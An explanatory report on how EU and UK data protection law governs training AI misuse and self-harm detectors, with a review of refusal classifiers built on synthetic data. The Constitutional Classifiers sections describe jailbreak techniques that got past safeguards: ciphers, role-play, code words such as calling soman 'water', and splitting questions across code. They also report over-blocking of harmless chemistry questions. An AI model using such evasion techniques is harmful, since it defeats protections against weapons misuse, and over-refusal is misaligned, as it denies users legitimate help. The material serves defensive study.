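National regulators add their own advice, and they are strict about different things. France's regulator, the CNIL, recommends synthetic data in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), but only where it does not harm the model's performance. Its example is a system that detects weapons in images. With computer-generated pictures, the developer would not have to collect images that suggest real people have committed an offence, and could more easily vary the people and weapons shown. On this wording, if training on synthetic data made the system detect two fewer weapons in every hundred, the developer would have a reason to keep using real data.

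The British approach is stricter. In its AI guidance, as it stood in November 2024, the ICO acknowledges that more data generally make a model more accurate, but tells developers to use fewer people's data, or fewer details about each person, if they can still achieve "sufficient accuracy". The developer in the example would have to explain why catching 93 requests was insufficient.

The ICO also forbids collecting personal data "on the off-chance" that they will be useful, even if they later prove to be. A safety team may be able to store conversations to prepare for a foreseeable kind of misuse that might never happen, but it has to justify storing them.

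Neither regulator treats synthetic data as a complete answer. The ICO notes that developers generally need some real data to make synthetic data realistic, and that an unusual person may remain recognisable in the result. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) suggest that a developer could consider synthetic data before collecting anything. After collecting real data, the developer could filter them, replace some or all of them with synthetic data where feasible, or anonymise or pseudonymise them.

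The CNIL is most demanding about private conversations. It gives the hypothetical example of an online coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on exchanges between clients and their coaches. The platform needs the clients' consent because they expect confidentiality and could not reasonably anticipate this use.

A misuse detector for a chatbot differs in two ways. The chatbot's users already know that they are using an AI service, which the CNIL considers relevant. Preventing fraud also serves the public, which the CNIL says gives an interest more weight. But many people confide in chatbots much as they would in a coach. A developer that trains on those conversations without consent takes a considerable legal risk in France, even if its purpose is safety.

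In another CNIL example, a shop uses cameras to spot customers' mistakes at self-service tills and wants to reuse the footage to improve the system. The CNIL thinks the balance will generally favour the shop if it keeps the footage in a form that makes customers hard to identify, tells them about the system and lets them object easily. A developer that retrains a detector on its own mistakes is doing something similar, although a chat can reveal far more about a person than footage from a till.

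### Does safety work count as scientific research?

The GDPR gives scientific researchers more freedom to reuse and keep data, so it matters whether safety work counts as scientific research. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) propose six factors for deciding this. The board adopted the draft on 15 April 2026 and planned to take comments until 25 June, according to Island.is, the Icelandic government's website. In mid-November, the EDPB's website still listed the April draft and no final version.

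Regulators can presume that a project is research if it meets all six factors. If it does not, its organisers must justify calling it research. Commercial projects can qualify. The table applies the factors to three typical cases.

| Factor | University group | Non-profit evaluator | Company safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical, systematic approach | Normally met by a research plan | Met if it plans its tests properly | Met by planned experiments, but doubtful for routine tuning |
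| Ethical standards | Can use the university's ethics committee | May need an outside committee | May need an outside committee |
| Verifiable results, open to criticism | Met by publication | Doubtful if the company it tests can block publication | Met if it publishes its methods and results |
| Independent, qualified researchers | Met unless a funder controls the work | Depends on its contracts with AI companies | Doubtful if managers choose the questions and control publication |
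| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Normally met | Normally met | Can be met alongside a commercial aim |
| Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways | Normally met | Met by new tests or findings | Met by a new method, but not by routine maintenance |

The university group has the easiest case, but its university status alone is not enough, because its independence is in doubt if an AI company supplies the conversations and can veto the paper. The non-profit evaluator has the same problem whenever it depends on a company for access. Its staff do not need doctorates, because the EDPB also accepts proven experience.

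Whether a company team's work counts as research will vary by project. In one example, the board counts a start-up's study with a university of bias in generative AI as research, even though the start-up may use the results commercially. The partners submit the project to an independent ethics board and publish a peer-reviewed paper. In another example, the board does not count a retailer's analysis of its own customers, which marketing staff carry out for the company's benefit and never publish. A safety team that adjusts a blocking threshold using last week's chats is closer to the retailer, even if its aim is good. The same team might qualify when it runs a controlled comparison of two training methods and publishes the results.

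Openness is a particular problem for safety research because publishing a successful attack may help attackers. The draft lets researchers limit access to their results for legitimate reasons "such as" intellectual property and trade secrets. It does not mention security, but the words "such as" mean that security could also qualify. Researchers would have a stronger case if they published the method and error rates and withheld only the dangerous details.

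### What the research rules relax

The main benefit of qualifying as scientific research is that data can be reused more easily. A company that collected data for one purpose normally has to check whether a new purpose is compatible with it, but the EDPB presumes that scientific research is compatible, even when the company passes the data to a university. The researchers still need a legal basis. They can often rely on the original one if it was legitimate interest, but they may not be able to if users consented only to something else.

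A company that collects conversations for research and later wants to use them to improve a commercial detector must carry out the ordinary compatibility check, because the presumption does not apply in reverse.

Researchers may also keep data after the original project ends, but they must name at least an area of future research, and that research must be reasonably foreseeable. They do not need a complete plan for it. "Detecting fraud in chatbot conversations" would probably be specific enough, while "AI safety" might not be, because it could cover almost anything. Researchers who store data for long periods must regularly review whether they still need it. Research carries significant weight in the balancing test, and researchers can refuse a request to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the project.

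Data minimisation applies in full. Researchers should use anonymised data if it will serve the purpose, pseudonymised data if it won't, and directly identifiable data only if strictly necessary. A study of how scammers change tactics over several weeks might need a code linking each account's messages, but it would rarely need the account holder's name. Health data and other special category data need a separate exemption.

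Researchers must add safeguards that suit the risk. The board's suggestions include ethics review, secure systems that stop researchers from downloading the data, and a promise that the results will not affect the people studied. A safety team could not make that promise if it used its research to ban accounts. It would have to separate the study from enforcement or choose other safeguards.

Responding to the consultation, the privacy think tank CIPL (2026) welcomed the attempt to clarify the rules but complained that countries keep interpreting them differently. The draft can fix only part of this, because the board says the GDPR leaves ample room for national law on research, and the draft does not cover those laws. A project with partners in France and Germany could satisfy all six factors and still have to follow two sets of national rules.

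A related dispute concerns the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus, which would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, as Wyber explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026). In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2026, Science Europe argues that the definition should depend on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected contribution to innovation. It wants the definition to include exploratory studies and attempts to reproduce earlier results.

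The same concern applies, less strongly, to the EDPB's sixth factor. An evaluator that repeats a company's safety test and gets the same result discovers nothing new, although confirming the result adds to knowledge. The draft already accepts exploratory work that has an objective but no hypothesis, so adding a sentence about repeat studies would probably address the concern.

### A written assessment for a misuse detector

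Suppose a chatbot company wants to train a detector on users' conversations to find accounts that write romance scams. "We need real data to keep users safe" would tell a regulator almost nothing. Taken together, the guidance calls for an assessment that covers at least the following:

1. **Purpose and stage.** The company names the kind of scam it wants to detect, and says whether it needs the conversations for training, tuning, testing or more than one of these. It treats each use separately.
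2. **Evidence of the problem.** It records past cases, complaints or other signs that the risk is real and present.
3. **What the data will contribute.** It explains what the detector should learn from them, such as how a scammer builds trust over several chats.
4. **Alternatives.** It compares invented conversations, published scam messages and volunteers' chats with the real conversations it wants. It reports missed scams and false alarms for each option on the same test, and explains why it rejected any option it did not try.
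5. **Amount.** It states how many people and conversations it will use, over what period and with which details, and why a smaller set would not be enough.
6. **Safeguards.** It says who can read the conversations, how it will remove names, when it will delete the data and how it will check whether the finished model reveals anything about the people in them.
7. **Balance.** It considers everyone affected, including children and the scam victims whose messages a scammer may have pasted into the chatbot. It records what users knew and whether they could object.
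8. **Review.** It sets a date for repeating the comparison. The CNIL expects developers to take account of technical progress that reduces the need for personal data, so an assessment written before a better text generator came out may no longer hold.

The company must compare the alternatives and complete its assessment before it uses the conversations, but it cannot measure how much they help until it has used some. The guidance does not resolve this directly, but the CNIL asks developers to judge necessity on the information they have, which could allow a small pilot.

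The company could first build a detector from invented conversations, test it on a limited sample of real ones, and then delete the sample. If the detector missed too many scams, the company could train a second version on a small set of real conversations and measure the difference. This pilot would need its own assessment, because under the ICO's rule a good result could not justify the collection afterwards. But the regulator could consider the measured difference if the company asked to use more real conversations.

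## When may health, sexual, political or crime-related data be used?

Article 9 GDPR bans the use of special category data, which includes data revealing someone's health, sex life, religion or politics, unless one of ten exceptions applies. A developer therefore cannot rely on a legitimate interest and a careful written assessment alone. Even when an exception applies, the developer must have a legal basis under Article 6 and use no more data than it needs. Article 10 sets a separate rule for data about crime.

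These rules apply to safety tools unusually often, because many of the harms the tools look for involve subjects that the law protects. A self-harm detector learns from messages about depression and suicide attempts, which are health data. An extremism detector needs political and religious statements, including forceful ones from nonviolent people, to learn to distinguish them from recruitment. A misuse detector may store a record that a particular customer is suspected of fraud.

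### How ordinary chats become special category data

Article 9 can apply even to a developer with no interest in sensitive subjects. In the German case against Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and other data as a block and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. It does not matter whether the company wanted the information or whether it is true.

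The court interpreted "health data" just as broadly in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), which concerned a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. It held that an order for a pharmacy-only medicine counts as health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying it for someone else.

Any large sample of chatbot conversations will therefore contain some special category data. OpenAI estimates that about 15 in 10,000 users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Presumably far more mention a prescription or a church service. Training even a scam detector on real chats raises an Article 9 problem, though the developer can reduce it by filtering out messages about health or religion.

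### Which exceptions could apply?

Explicit consent is the most straightforward exception. Some users would agree to donate conversations for safety work, but scammers would not, and a person in a mental health crisis may be unable to choose freely. Users also write about other people. A woman who asks a chatbot how to help her psychotic brother can consent to the use of her own data but not his.

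Another exception covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". Developers could train an extremism detector on a recruiter's public posts or a politician's speeches. In the Meta case, the CJEU required a deliberate choice to show the information to an unlimited number of people, so private chats do not qualify. A detector trained only on public posts might work less well on private chats, since recruiters may speak differently there.

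Even for suicide prevention, the exception for vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It could let a company tell an ambulance service about a user who has taken an overdose and stopped replying. It would not cover training on thousands of old conversations, because the company could have asked most of those users for consent.

The health care exception is also narrow. A hospital might rely on it to build a tool for its own patients, under the responsibility of staff with a duty of confidentiality. It does not fit a general chatbot company, which is not treating its users. The public health and research exceptions both need a basis in EU or national law. The research exception could cover a controlled study of suicide detection, but it would not cover running the finished detector.

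The remaining exception, for "substantial public interest", fits safety work best. Preventing suicide, terrorism and fraud all seem to qualify. But an EU or national law must authorise the use, and that law must be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. Without such a law, a developer cannot rely on the exception, even with an excellent purpose and good experimental evidence.

### Suspected crimes

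Article 10 is stricter in that consent does not lift its restrictions. A company may use data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the use and provides safeguards.

The law is less clear on when a suspicion becomes data about an offence. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that information about criminal proceedings counts as such data even if no court has established that the person committed the crime. A chatbot company's label "probable romance scam" is not information about proceedings, and a regulator could argue either way about whether it counts. The German phone companies had an easier case because the records they shared listed contracts, not suspected frauds.

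Developers can reduce the risk by labelling conduct instead of people. A scam detector's training examples may need to show that a message fits a scam pattern, but they don't need to identify the sender. Enforcement is different because a company has to connect the message to an account before it can ban the scammer.

### The British conditions

The UK has done more than the EU to write the missing laws. Schedule 1 to its Data Protection Act 2018 lists purposes that can count as a substantial public interest, and two of them suit safety tools. For most of the listed purposes, the company must also keep a policy document explaining how it complies and how long it will hold the data.

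One condition covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts. The use must be necessary for that purpose and for reasons of substantial public interest, and asking for consent must be likely to defeat the purpose. A company that asked suspected scammers for permission to study their messages would warn them. But a detector also learns from large numbers of innocent conversations, and asking those users for consent would not tip anyone off. The condition therefore covers harmful training examples better than harmless ones. It also does not cover extreme opinions that are lawful.

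Suicide is not a crime in the UK, so a self-harm detector would depend mainly on the other condition, safeguarding. A company may use special category data without consent to protect children, or adults at risk, from physical, mental or emotional harm. It must have a good reason for not getting consent, for example because it could not reasonably be expected to do so. Under the Act, the protection can relate to "a type of individual", which helps a developer who wants to train a detector for future users, not only to rescue one person.

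For adults, though, the definition is narrow. The company must have reasonable cause to suspect that the person has needs for care and support, is suffering or at risk of harm, and is unable to protect themselves as a result of those needs. A student in a sudden crisis after a break-up may not meet it. The test is also circular, because a company usually has no cause to suspect anything until its detector has read the messages. The condition works best for a service whose users are mostly under 18, or for conversations that someone has already flagged.

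British law expressly includes alleged offences in crime data, so the term clearly covers suspicions. But it also lets companies use the conditions in this list for such data without separately proving a substantial public interest.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also relaxed the rules by creating "recognised legitimate interests", which include preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A company relying on one of these need not balance its interest against people's rights, but it must still show necessity. The change affects only the legal basis under Article 6, so a team working on self-harm would still have to satisfy Schedule 1.

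### A necessity test written for AI

The EU has passed a law of this kind for finding and correcting bias in AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added Article 4a to the AI Act in July 2026, declares this work a substantial public interest. Developers may therefore use special category data to check, for example, whether a hiring system unfairly rejects disabled applicants.

The AI Act had allowed this since 2024, but only for providers of high-risk systems and only where "strictly necessary". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other systems and requiring only that the use be "necessary". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued for keeping the stricter standard in a joint opinion in January 2026, National Law Review reports. The member states' governments put "strictly" back in their negotiating position, and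 the word stayed in the final law. The final law did widen the permission to cover organisations that use AI as well as those that build it.

The six conditions attached to the word matter more than the word. The table lists them as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them, and explains what each would require if it applied to a misuse detector.

| Condition for bias work | Equivalent for a misuse detector |
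|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Comparison of detectors trained on invented, anonymised and real conversations |
| Technical limits on reuse, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Codes in place of account names, and a block on using the chats for advertising or general training |
| Strict, documented controls on access, and confidentiality duties for authorised staff | A log of every occasion on which an investigator opens a conversation |
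| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | No outside labellers or evaluators, and no sharing with other companies |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Deletion after training or on a fixed date, including any saved test set |
| Written reasons why the use was strictly necessary and other data would not do | A record of the comparison, with error rates for each option |

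The condition on synthetic data is probably harder to meet than the CJEU's usual test, because under Article 4a other data only has to work "effectively", not "just as effectively", to rule out using sensitive data. If real messages raised a detector's catch rate only from 93% to 95%, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the detector was already effective without them.

The ban on sharing would cause a misuse team the most trouble. Companies often want outside specialists to label difficult examples, and an independent evaluator cannot test a detector on real conversations without seeing some. Fraudsters also move between services, so if two companies can never share examples, both may have weaker detectors.

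Deletion would also be awkward because scammers keep changing their methods, so the task of detecting them has no natural end. A team correcting a bias, by contrast, can reach a point where the system treats groups fairly and the data are no longer needed. For scam detection, the retention period would have to determine when the data are deleted. Losing the old test set would also make it harder for a developer to check that next year's detector still catches last year's scams. The developer could keep the error rates and replace the messages with invented ones that share their features.

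These are only analogies, because Article 4a is limited to bias. If a detector misses twice as many suicidal messages from older men as from young women, it may be biased, and Article 4a could help the developer investigate the difference. It would not help with a high overall error rate, such as missing half of all suicidal messages, even though that failure may endanger more people.

A safety team can still make some use of the article, because it now covers any AI system or model if a bias is likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. An extremism detector that flags ordinary Muslim prayers as suspicious would probably qualify. The team could use data on users' religion to measure the problem, provided that invented or anonymised examples would not reveal it. But the article lifts only the ban on special category data. If the test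 also required a list of users suspected of terrorism, Article 10 GDPR would still apply to the list.

The same regulation mentions content classifiers and abuse detection among the safeguards that can keep an image generator outside a new ban on systems that make abuse images. It also says that tracking misuse cases must fully comply with data protection law. So lawmakers encourage companies to build these tools but have provided no counterpart to Article 4a for training them.

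### The Council's plan for the GDPR

The proposed Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR and define scientific research. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on the bill in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new Article 88bis would say companies may rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or run AI. Governments had opposed a similar clause months earlier. In April, Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's talks, proposed dropping it. An explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), said the clause added nothing because regulators already accepted legitimate interest for AI. The note also reported governments' worries that the GDPR should not single out a technology, and that naming one legal ground might make it look superior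 to the others. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, proved premature. By September, with Ireland in the chair, a leaked draft had brought the clause back, and ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

Irish ministers quoted by White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, said the bill would reduce compliance costs and make European firms more competitive while maintaining high privacy standards. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, had complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplifying the rules. An express clause would at least spare developers the argument over whether AI training can ever rest on legitimate interest.

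The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, calls the clause "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that companies could use almost any personal data for AI, including chats from decades ago. The group also points out that the safeguards in the clause already apply under the GDPR. This objection is sound, because restating existing duties adds no protection.

The claim by noyb that AI use would become lawful almost automatically is more doubtful. Cornelißen reads the clause as still requiring a company's interest to be weighed against people's rights, because that test is part of the legal ground the clause relies on. If so, the clause would change the law little. But a regulator might hesitate to rule against a company that could cite an article written for AI, so noyb may be partly right about the practical effect.

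The most useful change for misuse detectors may be to the right to object. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, which would have let scammers withdraw their own messages from a training set. The Council refers instead to the existing right in Article 21 GDPR, which lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling legitimate grounds.

### Would the new exception help a safety detector?

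Article 88bis would not lift the ban on special category data, so the Council proposes a separate exception for AI. It would apply only if such data are in the training set incidentally and the company did not collect them on purpose. According to Cornelißen, a company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must stop them from appearing in the system's answers or reaching third parties.

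Developers normally have to show that they need the data, but this exception applies only if they don't. For example, a team working on self-harm would fall outside the exception if it showed that only real accounts of suicidal thoughts would serve its purpose.

The Council's draft of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would require a company that needs special category data for its purpose to rely on the existing exceptions in Article 9 or on other laws, such as the AI Act's rules on bias. A Council of the EU paper describes the Commission's original proposal as similarly limited to companies that do not aim to process such data. So the dispute over AI training has never been about giving safety detectors the exception they would need.

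The exception could also apply to other tools. Suppose a team trains a refusal classifier for chemistry questions on public forum posts, and a few posters mention their asthma. The team has no use for that detail, so the exception could cover it, provided the team tried to keep such posts out and deleted those it found. It is less clear whether the exception would cover users' chats, because the May draft excluded special category data that a company collects through prompts, the text people type into an AI system. If the final law keeps that exclusion, a developer that trains on its users' prompts will not be able to rely on the exception, even when the sensitive details are accidental.

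A less noticed part of the Council's position, the proposed Article 25a, might help outside researchers more. Cornelißen writes that under this article, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A university that received coded conversations about self-harm could then study them without an Article 9 exception. The chatbot company would still need one because it holds the key. The university would also have to be confident that the text itself did not identify anyone, which is difficult when people describe their jobs, families and illnesses at length.

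None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and only then can it negotiate with the Council and the Commission. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, according to a June Council paper, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

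The governments also disagree. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb says that Germany supported it. Both could be right if they are describing different things. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so a German vote against the whole package would not show that Germany opposes easier AI training.

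## Can refusal classifiers be trained on invented examples?

A developer that trains on invented messages does not have to justify training on its customers' conversations, and it avoids most of the difficulties with health, religion and crime data. But the resulting classifier still has to work. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learned what to block by training on model-written text.

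### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues generated their examples from written rules, using a "helpful-only" model that had not been trained to refuse requests. They made more by translating these examples and disguising them with jailbreak techniques. The model still sometimes refused, so they used another model to filter out the refusals, which would have trained the classifiers incorrectly.

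For the prototype, a model also generated new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. The team later dropped this step because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden subjects.

The main real training data were harmless queries from outside contractors. How much these queries helped is unclear. In one experiment, adding harmless examples generated from the rules made the classifiers more than 40% more robust. But the classifiers were trained on the contractors' queries both with and without the generated examples, so the experiment does not show whether they needed those queries.

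Anthropic fairly describes the classifiers as trained on synthetic data, but the finished product also depended on real conversations. To choose the blocking thresholds, the team used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. It picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms on both sets below fixed limits. It then measured refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude users.

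### How well they worked

The prototype guarded Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the 405 people invited to attack it, about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Rewards went up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The most successful attacker matched the unrestricted model's detail on at most six questions, across several reports.

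Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why getting some answers past the classifiers helps an attacker less than it seems. Suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps, and that a novice with an unrestricted chatbot completes each step with probability 0.95. The chance of completing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Suppose the classifiers then let through full answers for 60% of the steps, and half-detailed answers, which work half the time, for the rest. The chance of completing each step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 to about 2 in a million. The model doesn't account for the fact that real novices can sometimes recover from a bad answer by asking again.

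However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A classifier that blocks that much will stop many attacks whatever it was trained on, so this test provides little evidence about the quality of the invented examples.

The improved version is better evidence. It covered only chemical weapons and had many more rules about what to allow. It cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of users' conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the system needed 23.7% more computation.

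The classifiers wrongly blocked chemistry questions more often than most others. They blocked a further 3.4% of the chemistry conversations in a WildChat sample, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes on science questions, so the invented examples were probably not the only cause.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system that guarded eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful tricks included ciphers, role-play and calling the nerve agent soman "water". The contest was easier than a real attack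 because an automatic grader told people whether their answers were good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the contest.

### The next generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic described two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble them. An attacker could also ask for the answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which could get past a classifier that checked only the answer.

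The team solved this with a single classifier that checks each answer together with the question. It took a lot of compute to run, so the team put a lighter classifier in front of it, and later replaced the lighter one with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing. In the final version, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

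The table compares the four designs. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's answer.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
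| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version had the lowest rate of breaches, but the numbers are too small to rank the three newer designs with confidence, and the team changed the rewards and questions between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

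Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% more computation and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop seems to have come before the redesign, since the older pair of classifiers, as rebuilt for this comparison, already refused only 0.073% of traffic.

The older classifiers missed coded answers because they checked each answer without its question, and training on real weapons requests would not have fixed that. The first new design used synthetic training data made the same way as before. The probe needed only about a quarter of the available examples, and adding more did not improve it.

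The newer training data were probably not all invented, though. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers and chose only attackers whose exchanges had never been used in training, which implies that other attackers' exchanges had been. The attackers had agreed to attack the system, so using their messages is much easier to justify than using customers' chats. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that data more like real traffic could produce better classifiers, but only as an idea for future work.

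### Invented requests with real phrasing

*HaloGuard 1.0*, published in July 2026, applies Anthropic's approach to a classifier that anyone can download. The classifier checks requests but not answers. Its developers generated most of its 1,259,451 examples from written rules covering 2,940 narrow subjects, and translated many of them. The examples cover 46 languages besides English. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless requests close to a forbidden subject, and the rest are everyday requests.

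Invented requests tend to be tidier and more explicit than real ones, so a classifier may learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the harm. Translation can cause a similar problem. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

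To make HaloGuard's synthetic English examples more realistic, the developers drew on about 161,000 existing prompts, mostly from public safety datasets. These included about 5,600 from WildChat and 5,100 from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot. The generator wrote each new harmful request and its harmless twin in the length, tone and vocabulary of a real prompt. The developers also added some of the existing prompts to the training set as difficult harmless examples.

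The developers tested two sizes of the classifier on seven public benchmarks. The smaller version had an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 and the larger 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Several rivals were trained mainly on collected and labelled messages, which suggests that collected data are not always better.

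HaloGuard may have had an advantage because it borrowed style from the training portions of some of the datasets it was tested on. That cannot fully explain its lead, because it also led by 87.4 to 81.0 on an OpenAI benchmark that is not among its listed sources. Its lowest score was on ToxicChat, where it still beat every rival.

The benchmarks are not fully reliable. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and concluded that most of the harmful requests it seemed to miss had been mislabelled. They judged this by HaloGuard's own rules, so the finding is hardly independent. But people do disagree about what is harmful, and messages written by real people can also be mislabelled.

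### Do images need more than text?

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the chipmaker Nvidia that checks pictures as well as text. Nvidia's annotators labelled part of the training data, and 99% of the images in that part are real photographs or text on a plain background. Nvidia chose these because, according to the paper, earlier datasets relied heavily on generated images, which were often blurry and did not look like the pictures people actually send.

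Most of these photographs did not have to be dangerous, because even a picture of a kitchen knife becomes a safety problem when the accompanying text asks how to hurt someone with it. The annotators took images from approved sources such as Wikimedia and in some cases wrote the harmful request themselves. Nvidia generated examples for harms that were rare, legally restricted or unsafe for staff to write about.

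Singh and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.81 out of 1 on two image benchmarks, against 0.68 for the best rival. But the benchmarks come from earlier work that they criticise for using generated images, so a high score cannot show that training on photographs helps with photographs. The score also reflects everything else in the training data. A fairer experiment would train the same model once on photographs and once on generated images, and test both versions on pictures from users.

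Images may be harder to invent than text. A language model writes text, as a user does, but a generated picture may differ from a photograph in sharpness, lighting or background detail, and a classifier can learn those differences. Better image generators should narrow the gap. France's data protection regulator recommends using computer-generated pictures to train weapon detectors if this does not harm performance, and Nvidia's results do not settle whether it would.

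Real photographs have their own problems. Annotators who had to find a photograph to match a written caption worked 25–30% more slowly than those who received a photograph and wrote a request to go with it. Nvidia's pictures came from a small number of sources, which may over-represent some places and groups of people. A photograph of a recognisable person is also personal data, even if it is on Wikimedia.

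### Comparing real and invented text directly

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared real harmful text with invented text on the same subjects. An unrestricted model rewrote 200 posts from the message board 4chan that OpenAI's moderation tool had labelled harmful. The tool also flagged 184 of the rewritten posts as harmful, which gave 184 matched pairs.

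The team then asked nine chat models to do nine harmless tasks with both versions, such as translating or summarising the text. They counted how many of the nine tasks led to a harmful answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average was 4.102 with the real posts and 4.100 with the rewritten ones. The largest difference for any model was less than 0.1 of a task, and they found no significant differences.

This is mildly encouraging for synthetic data, but the test measured how finished chat models respond to a text, not how well a classifier learns from it. A classifier in training might pick up on differences in wording that do not affect a chat model's response. The rewritten posts also started from real ones, so they kept the ideas and targets that real people had chosen. A model working only from a written rule would have to generate those itself. The team also dropped the 16 rewrites that the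 tool classified as no longer harmful, so the remaining pairs were bound to be fairly similar.

The sample is also small, at 184 posts. In the earlier example, a detector trained on real messages caught 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and one trained on invented messages caught 93. In a sample of this size, that difference would be about four posts, which could easily be chance. And 4chan posts are mostly insults and threats, so even a much larger test would provide little evidence about detecting requests for weapons or conversations with scammers.

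### Classifiers that apply a written policy

Any capable language model can act as a classifier to some extent without new training examples if the developer gives it the rules when it is used. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using instructions alone, instructions to reason first, and a prompt with 32 examples. The trained classifiers, though built on a smaller model, stopped more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests than any of these. They also cost less to run. Putting more examples in the prompt helped, but made it longer. Training on examples was therefore worthwhile, and invented examples were enough to produce this advantage.

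Nvidia trained its classifier to apply policies that a customer writes. It trained the classifier on examples of other policies, in areas such as healthcare, finance and education, so a company with a new rule does not need to collect examples of people breaking it. Singh and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.85 on two benchmarks of this ability, compared with 0.83 for the best rival.

The classifier scored 1.00 on a policy for a language-learning service but only 0.72 on one for a game. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its score on the game policy rose to 0.83, but its score on a film company's policy fell from 0.86 to 0.73.

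A policy-reading classifier is an obvious alternative for a developer facing a necessity test to try first. It needs little more than a written rule and a test set, and it can be used on a new kind of misuse before anyone has collected examples. If it performs badly, the developer can cite the test results when asking for more data. A developer that has not tried one will find it harder to explain why it needs its customers' messages.

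### When the invented examples are dangerous

Synthetic data reduce privacy risks more than security risks. Anthropic needed harmful answers to train the classifier that checked Claude's answers, and it used its helpful-only model to write them. If those answers are accurate, the training set could be more useful to an attacker than scattered documents, because it is sorted by subject and covers each stage of production. The answer keys used for grading attacks are also sensitive because they list the details a good answer should contain.

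Training on requests is safer than training on answers, because a question like "How do I purify this chemical?" contains very little information, while the answer may contain a lot. HaloGuard's training set consists of requests, and its developers forbade operational detail in the harmless counterparts. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier trained to check requests also worked well on questions and answers together, without special training. This suggests developers might need fewer harmful answers, though the conversations in that classifier's training data may have included some.

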